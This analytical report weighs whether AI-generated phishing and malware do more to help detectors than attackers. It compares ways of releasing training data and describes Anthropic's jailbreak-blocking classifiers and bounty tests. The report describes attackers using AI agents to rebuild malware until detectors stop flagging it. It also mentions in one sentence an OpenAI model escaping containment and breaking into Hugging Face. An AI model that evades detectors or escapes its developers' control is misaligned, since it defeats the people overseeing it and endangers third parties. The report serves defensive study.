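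Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key to a commercial AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If open-weight models met all their needs, attackers would have less reason to steal or buy access to commercial ones. Some may have just used whatever they found during a break-in. Even so, a provider's safeguards seem to deny at least some attackers a tool they want, so removing those safeguards would probably add some risk.

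### Malware that attackers rebuild after detection

Anthropic's September 2026 account also describes an attacker using AI to evade malware detectors. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. The group also used AI to run much of its phishing, and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

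Defenders have traditionally relied on detection to make attacks expensive, because once they recognised a piece of malware, the attacker had to pay skilled people to write another. Anthropic concludes that "AI has inverted the cost back onto defenders", because a capable attacker could in theory replace malware faster than defenders can learn to detect it.

This search is much like the one defenders perform in adversarial training. The difference favours attackers, because they can run it against the finished product, while developers have to guess which changes attackers will try. Detectors in the REPLICANT experiment did badly against changes they had not trained on. But Anthropic is describing detectors that recognise malware by its fixed features. A product that watches behaviour could catch a program that looks different if it still behaves the same way.

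Anthropic selected the most notable cases it had found and warns that they are not typical. It does not say how long the rebuilt malware stayed undetected or how many attempts each success took. Few of the AI-related malware samples in Unit 42's August count had turned up on customers' protected machines. Generated malware appears to help a few skilled groups considerably, but at the time of that count it was still much rarer than generated phishing.

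### Why software flaws are a separate question

Much of the optimism about AI and defence comes from work on software flaws. Bengio and colleagues report that one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had added to real software in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and fix it before release.

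Attackers can search for flaws with the same models, but developers can search before releasing the software and often have source code that attackers lack. Repairing a flaw also stops every attack that depends on it, without making the software more likely to flag harmless users. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument is most encouraging here, because defenders who search thoroughly enough could run out of flaws to fix.

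Developers of phishing filters have none of these advantages. They cannot remove people's susceptibility to deception, and catching more phishing may cause more false alarms. Malware detectors face the same trade-off. The success of models at finding software flaws is therefore a good reason to give those models to defenders, but it is weak evidence that generated phishing or malware will help defenders more than attackers.

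The UK agency's "marked rise" referred to attacks by people using AI agents. It doesn't measure how persuasive generated phishing has become or how often generated malware evades detectors, so citing it as evidence of either would be the opposite mistake. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

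### Slow adopters and large providers

Many organisations do not follow good security practice. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organisations" for companies that rely on old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had trained any staff in security during the previous year.

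Murphy and Stone think this neglect was once a fairly reasonable gamble. Attacks needed skilled people, who were far outnumbered by vulnerable companies, and a small company was seldom worth the effort. AI lowers the cost of each attack, so targets that were once unprofitable become worth attacking. The cost of personalised phishing fits this argument. A criminal who would not put half an hour of skilled work into getting one click from a small firm might easily spend 30 cents on it.

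Slow adoption also reduces the value of a better filter. In the worked example, the old filter has a recall of 90% and the new one 97%. If a share c of inboxes has the new filter, the number of victims is 30 − 21c.

| Share of inboxes with the new filter | Victims |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| 50% | 19.5 |
| 90% | 11.1 |
| 100% | 9 |

About 95% of inboxes would need the new filter to bring the total back to 10 victims. That would be enough only if attackers spread their emails evenly. If they could tell which inboxes still had the old filter, they could send all 10,000 emails there and get 30 victims again, although the people with the new filter would be safer.

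The best answer to this concern is that most organisations do not have to install a mail filter themselves. A large provider can improve the filter on its own servers and protect all its users at once, including employees of companies that never update anything. Google did this when it replaced part of Gmail's spam classifier. Murphy and Stone accept that large technology companies' security spending also protects people who use their services, but point out that many companies still run their own software and systems.

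The UK figures on updates are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a better filter would spread. They are more relevant to the success rate, because each business generally has to turn on two-factor authentication and train its own staff. Malware detectors fall in between, because a security company can send an update to all its customers within hours, but the update doesn't protect a business that never bought the product.

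Large providers still need examples before they can update a filter, and some come from users who report suspicious mail. Francia and colleagues found that as emails became more personal, participants who did not intend to click became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. If people do the same with real mail, providers will receive fewer examples of the personalised attacks that AI has made cheaper. Generated emails might then help fill the gap.

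The organisations that could spread a better filter most widely mostly have less need for generated attacks. Google and Microsoft already see enormous amounts of real phishing, while the university groups that lack real examples protect few inboxes. A university's synthetic collection would therefore do most good if training on it helped a large provider catch attacks that a filter trained only on the provider's own mail would miss.

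## Training detectors without handing over the generator

A university or security firm that generates attacks can improve other people's detectors without publishing the attacks or the program that wrote them. It could release measurements of the attacks, disabled copies, or only a detector trained on them. Malware researchers have long shared real attacks in these ways, and AI companies now train their own safeguards on harmful text they never publish. Holding material back limits the harm from a leak, but it usually makes the detector harder for outsiders to improve or check.

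### Measurements without the malware

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides data on 1.1 million Windows programs but not the programs themselves. For each file, it gives a set of measurements, the month the file first appeared and its hash, a short code that identifies the file but does not contain it. It also includes the code that computes the measurements, so researchers can add their own files.

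Anderson and Roth withheld the program files mostly for legal reasons. Copyright often protects harmless programs, and VirusTotal forbids its customers to pass on the files they download. They also saw some risk in promoting a large malware collection to people outside the security field, who might not take precautions. They were less worried about supplying criminals, since public repositories already offered many malicious files.

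Legal restrictions also prevented Joyce and colleagues from releasing the files behind EMBER2024. They instead published code that downloads the files for anyone with a VirusTotal key, which leaves VirusTotal to decide who gets the malware.

Withholding the files did not make the original EMBER detector less accurate. Anderson and Roth trained it on measurements of the files, and trained another detector, MalConv, on the raw files. With 0.1% of harmless files wrongly flagged, the EMBER detector caught about 93% of malware and MalConv caught 92.2%. A laptop computed the measurements in 20 hours and trained the EMBER detector in three, while MalConv needed ten days on two graphics processors. The test was fairly easy, though, because more than 40 antivirus products had flagged each malicious file in it.

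The main drawback is that a researcher who has only the measurements cannot add new ones or train detectors that read raw bytes, such as those that Lucas and colleagues later made more robust.

A laboratory could treat generated malware the same way by making working files on isolated machines, keeping the files to itself, and publishing only their measurements. The measurements would reflect changes that an attacker could really make, unlike the made-up lists that helped the malware detector so little in Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiment.

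Publishing hashes can undo some of this protection, because people can use them to look up real malware in public repositories. *RS-Del* (2023), a paper on making malware detectors provably robust, obtained malicious files this way from the hashes in an earlier dataset, whose makers had not published the files themselves. A hash of newly generated malware would not help anyone get the file unless somebody had uploaded it.

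Measurements are also useful to people who study attacks. In a retrospective published with EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues found that 36.2% of a sample of papers citing the original EMBER were about defence and 18.1% were about offence, such as evading malware detectors. The second figure does not measure misuse, because much offensive research aims to find weaknesses so that others can fix them.

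### Disarmed malware

In *SOREL-20M*, Harang and Rudd (2020) complained that EMBER's measurements limited researchers' ability to develop new features or realistic adversarial examples. They worked with the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs to release measurements of nearly 20 million files, along with disarmed copies of the 9.9 million malicious ones. They withheld the harmless files because of possible intellectual property claims.

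A larger collection makes it possible to measure a detector's false-positive rate more precisely. EMBER's test set has 100,000 harmless files, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 100 of them, and chance alone could move that count by about 20% either way. SOREL-20M's suggested test set has 2.8 million harmless files, so the same detector would wrongly flag about 2,800, and chance could move that count by about 4%.

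Disarmed files are less useful for developing new kinds of detector. A researcher can compute a new measurement for the malware but not for the withheld harmless files, so training a detector on that measurement requires harmless programs from elsewhere. Harang and Rudd acknowledge that this hinders direct comparisons between models. Researchers also cannot observe what a disarmed program does when it runs, which a detector that watches behaviour would need.

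Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) concedes that a skilled attacker might learn techniques from the samples or use them to build attack tools. But it argues that restoring the files would take knowledge, skill and time, and that attackers had easier and cheaper sources. The samples also came from malware that had been circulating for some time. Sophos AI expected that the servers the malware depended on had gone offline and that antivirus products would recognise the vast majority of it.

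This reasoning is convincing for old malware, but most of it fails for new malware. Antivirus products have no record of a newly generated file, and attackers cannot download it elsewhere. Only disarming the files would still protect the public, and Sophos AI did not claim that disarming would stop a skilled attacker. A laboratory could send its files to antivirus companies before publication, but this would create the extra work that vendors complained about in 2006.

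A release of this kind is also hard to take back. *Binary-30K* (2025) reused 365 of the disarmed samples five years later in a dataset for studying files without running them, though it still handled all its malware on isolated networks. Sophos AI still offers the full collection through Amazon's registry of open data.

### Real attacks for approved researchers

Some collections contain complete attacks but restrict who may see them. The Anti-Phishing Working Group collects suspected phishing emails from its members and checks them. Park and colleagues got their collection from the group. Before analysing it with a commercial language model, they removed recipients' addresses and other details that could identify the people who had reported the emails.

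A filter trained on such a collection loses almost nothing, because the researchers have the full text, but outsiders cannot check the result without the same access. Checking Park and colleagues' findings, for example, requires a separate agreement with the coalition.

For generated phishing, by contrast, the only purpose of vetting under the same arrangement would be to keep convincing text away from criminals. Vetting would lead to the same kinds of mistakes as verified access to a model. These mistakes would be harder to reverse than those a model provider can correct by closing an account, because a laboratory cannot recall a copied dataset. However, a dishonest researcher would get a limited number of emails from a fixed dataset, whereas a generator can keep producing them.

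### Detectors sold without their training data

A firm can also keep all its generated attacks private and release only the detector, because a finished detector doesn't need the model that generated its training data. Eskandarian and colleagues trained a compact filter on examples from commercial models, and it runs without those models. Palo Alto Networks sells a detector trained partly on rewritten malicious scripts.

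Outsiders, including customers, can still run a retrospective test on such a detector to measure its recall and false alarms without seeing the training data. They can't tell how much the generated attacks contributed to those results, because only the firm can train a second copy without those attacks.

Attackers can learn from the detector too, by changing an attack until it passes. The REPLICANT program sometimes got past even hardened detectors this way. Keeping the detector on the firm's own servers makes these repeated attempts slower and easier to notice, but customers then have to send the firm their mail or files.

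Anthropic requires security firms that want to use Claude to serve customers in a similar way to first obtain a tier of verified access, and then a separate approval for each service or product. Each approval usually takes about a week.

| Type of offering | What the customer can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but never prompt the model or see its raw output | Open to applications |
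| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool built on the model, without directing it or seeing its raw output | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Prompt the model, for example | Not available |

An earlier October version of Anthropic's rules gave a findings report and patched code as examples of finished work, and a scanner as an example of a product. Applications for products were not open then, so Anthropic has since loosened the rules a little. A named company officer must sign off on each offering. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

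These rules resemble the arrangement a detector developer would want, in which a vetted firm generates the attacks, its customers get the improved filter, and nobody else sees the emails. But Anthropic does not say whether a trained detector counts as finished work. Approved firms must also still follow the usage policy, which bans phishing content and limits training other models. Constrained products are allowed only at the defensive tier, which does not list making malware. A firm with Red Team Access might be able to generate malware as part of a managed service, but it would have to ask Anthropic.

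The rules mainly protect against misuse by customers. The firm's employees still see the raw output and could copy it. A report could also reveal an attack by describing it in too much detail. The required staff review is presumably meant to prevent this.

### Harmful text that stays inside an AI company

An AI company can generate harmful examples to train its own detectors without involving a second firm. Anthropic does this for classifiers that monitor conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers show how the arrangement works in a large service, although they are not spam filters.

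In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a constitution, a list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. The rules permit content about high-school chemistry, for instance, but not about obtaining restricted chemicals. An internal Anthropic model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers. Another model discards any refusals. The researchers translate, reword and disguise the examples for variety, and add harmless text from contractors. They train the classifiers on the resulting data, and say they left some details out of the paper for security reasons.

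When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples. Pajola and colleagues wanted E-PhishGen to do the same for phishing. Writing harmless examples for each category also helps to limit false alarms.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and use 23.7% more computing. These figures compare a model with classifiers to one without, so they do not show how much generated examples add to real ones. Generated examples might help an email provider much less, because it has millions of real phishing messages, while a company has few real examples for weapons.

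*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor trained on the same kind of generated data. It refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests and adds about 1% to computing costs. The improvement came largely from design. The new classifiers assess an answer together with the request that led to it, and a first check that uses little computation selects which conversations need a closer look. A company might therefore improve its detector considerably without generating any more attacks.

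Anthropic also let outsiders test the classifiers without seeing the training data. It invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every forbidden question. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one, though that version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. Participants in a later bounty programme found a universal jailbreak.

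Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the newest system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the first generation. That is less than a third of the earlier rate, but a single weakness is too few to rule out luck. Outsiders tested only how well the system stops attacks. The refusal rates come from Anthropic's own traffic, which nobody else can examine.

An email provider could copy most of this. It could generate phishing on its own servers, measure false alarms on real mail and pay outsiders to try to get messages past the filter. Smaller providers would benefit only if that provider sold or shared its filter.

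The arrangement also requires the company to keep a model that will write harmful text on request. Nobody outside the company needs access to it, but an employee could misuse it or a thief could steal it. A model kept in-house can also escape, as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did, though that model was far more capable than a phishing generator needs to be.

### Phishing emails about invented companies

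Researchers who want to publish phishing emails usually try to make them harmless by using fictional companies, invented web addresses or links that lead nowhere. This protects real employees and brands, but tests with human readers show that it does little to make the text itself less dangerous.

*Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* contains 77 legitimate and 69 phishing emails set in an invented energy company. ChatGPT wrote the emails in pairs, so that a real payroll notice, for example, has a fraudulent counterpart, and each was reviewed by hand. Thirty people then took a short course on spotting phishing and sorted all the emails. They judged 25.3% of the phishing emails to be legitimate, although they knew they were looking for phishing and had no connection with the company. A criminal who obtained these emails would have to change the names and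 links but could reuse the text that fooled people.

A text filter can learn a great deal from such emails for the same reason. NEST-Phish trained a standard classifier, a random forest, on the sender, subject and body, with an F1 score of 0.955. Adding six labelled cues, such as whether an email had an attachment or used urgent language, raised the score to 0.963. With only 146 emails, the difference in accuracy is about one email. Using the cues alone gave a score of 0.716.

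These scores are weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect real phishing, because it was trained and tested on emails from the same small collection. It labelled 95.9% of the emails correctly, compared with 82.1% for the human participants, but they had not studied other Nebulon emails first, so some of its advantage may come from quirks of the collection. It also did not rely on wording alone, since the text included the sender's address, and 74% of the phishing emails came from outside the company, compared with 18% of the legitimate ones.

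Toth and colleagues tested two language models on their much larger collection. Given only the subject and body of each message, the models had F1 scores for phishing of 0.893 and 0.939. Adding senders, links and attachment names raised the scores to 0.917 and 0.958. Most of the information the models used was therefore in the text, although many of the added details were invented.

Invented links lack the history and reputation that a working filter checks, so a detector that combines this information with the text would have to learn to use it from real mail.

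A filter trained on emails that use invented companies may also be worse at detecting criminals who impersonate well-known ones. Toth and colleagues' collection includes both kinds of organisation, so it could be used to measure this effect, but they do not report results separately for each. They published their prompts and scripts along with the emails, so anyone can generate more, which gives up most of the protection a fixed dataset offers.

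### Comparing the arrangements

The table marks a cell E if it is based on a measured result or a documented fact, and A if it is based on argument. Most of the evidence about malware concerns real files, so it applies to generated ones only by analogy.

| Arrangement | Benefit to the detector | What could leak | Outside checking | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements and hashes | As accurate as raw files in EMBER's test (E) | Known malware that others can find by its hash (E); little if the malware is new (A) | Others can repeat the training (E) | A laptop was enough (E) |
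| Disarmed malware | Allows new measurements, but not the study of behaviour (E) | Techniques, and files that a skilled attacker might restore (A) | Partial, because the harmless files are missing (E) | Large downloads, and permanent release (A) |
| Data for approved researchers | Nearly full (A) | Everything, if one recipient is careless or dishonest (A) | Only by others with an agreement (E) | Vetting and contracts (A) |
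| Detector only | Gains reported by one vendor, without false-positive rates (E) | Ways past the detector, found by trial and error (E) | Recall and false alarms, but not the value of the generated data (A) | The firm bears the cost of generation (A) |
| Managed service or constrained product | Not measured for detector training (A) | Raw output, through the firm's staff (A) | Customers can test the result but not see how the firm made it (A) | Separate approval for each offering (E) |
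| Generation inside an AI company | Jailbreak success cut from 86% to 4.4%; unknown for phishing (E) | The unrestricted model, through theft or escape (A) | Paid attackers can test it, but only the company can measure false alarms on its own traffic (E) | 23.7% more computing at first, later about 1% (E) |
| Phishing about invented companies | Text carries most of the signal (E); the gain on new real phishing is unknown (A) | Persuasive wording that fooled trained readers a quarter of the time (E) | Open to everyone (E) | Cheap to generate, slow to review by hand (A) |
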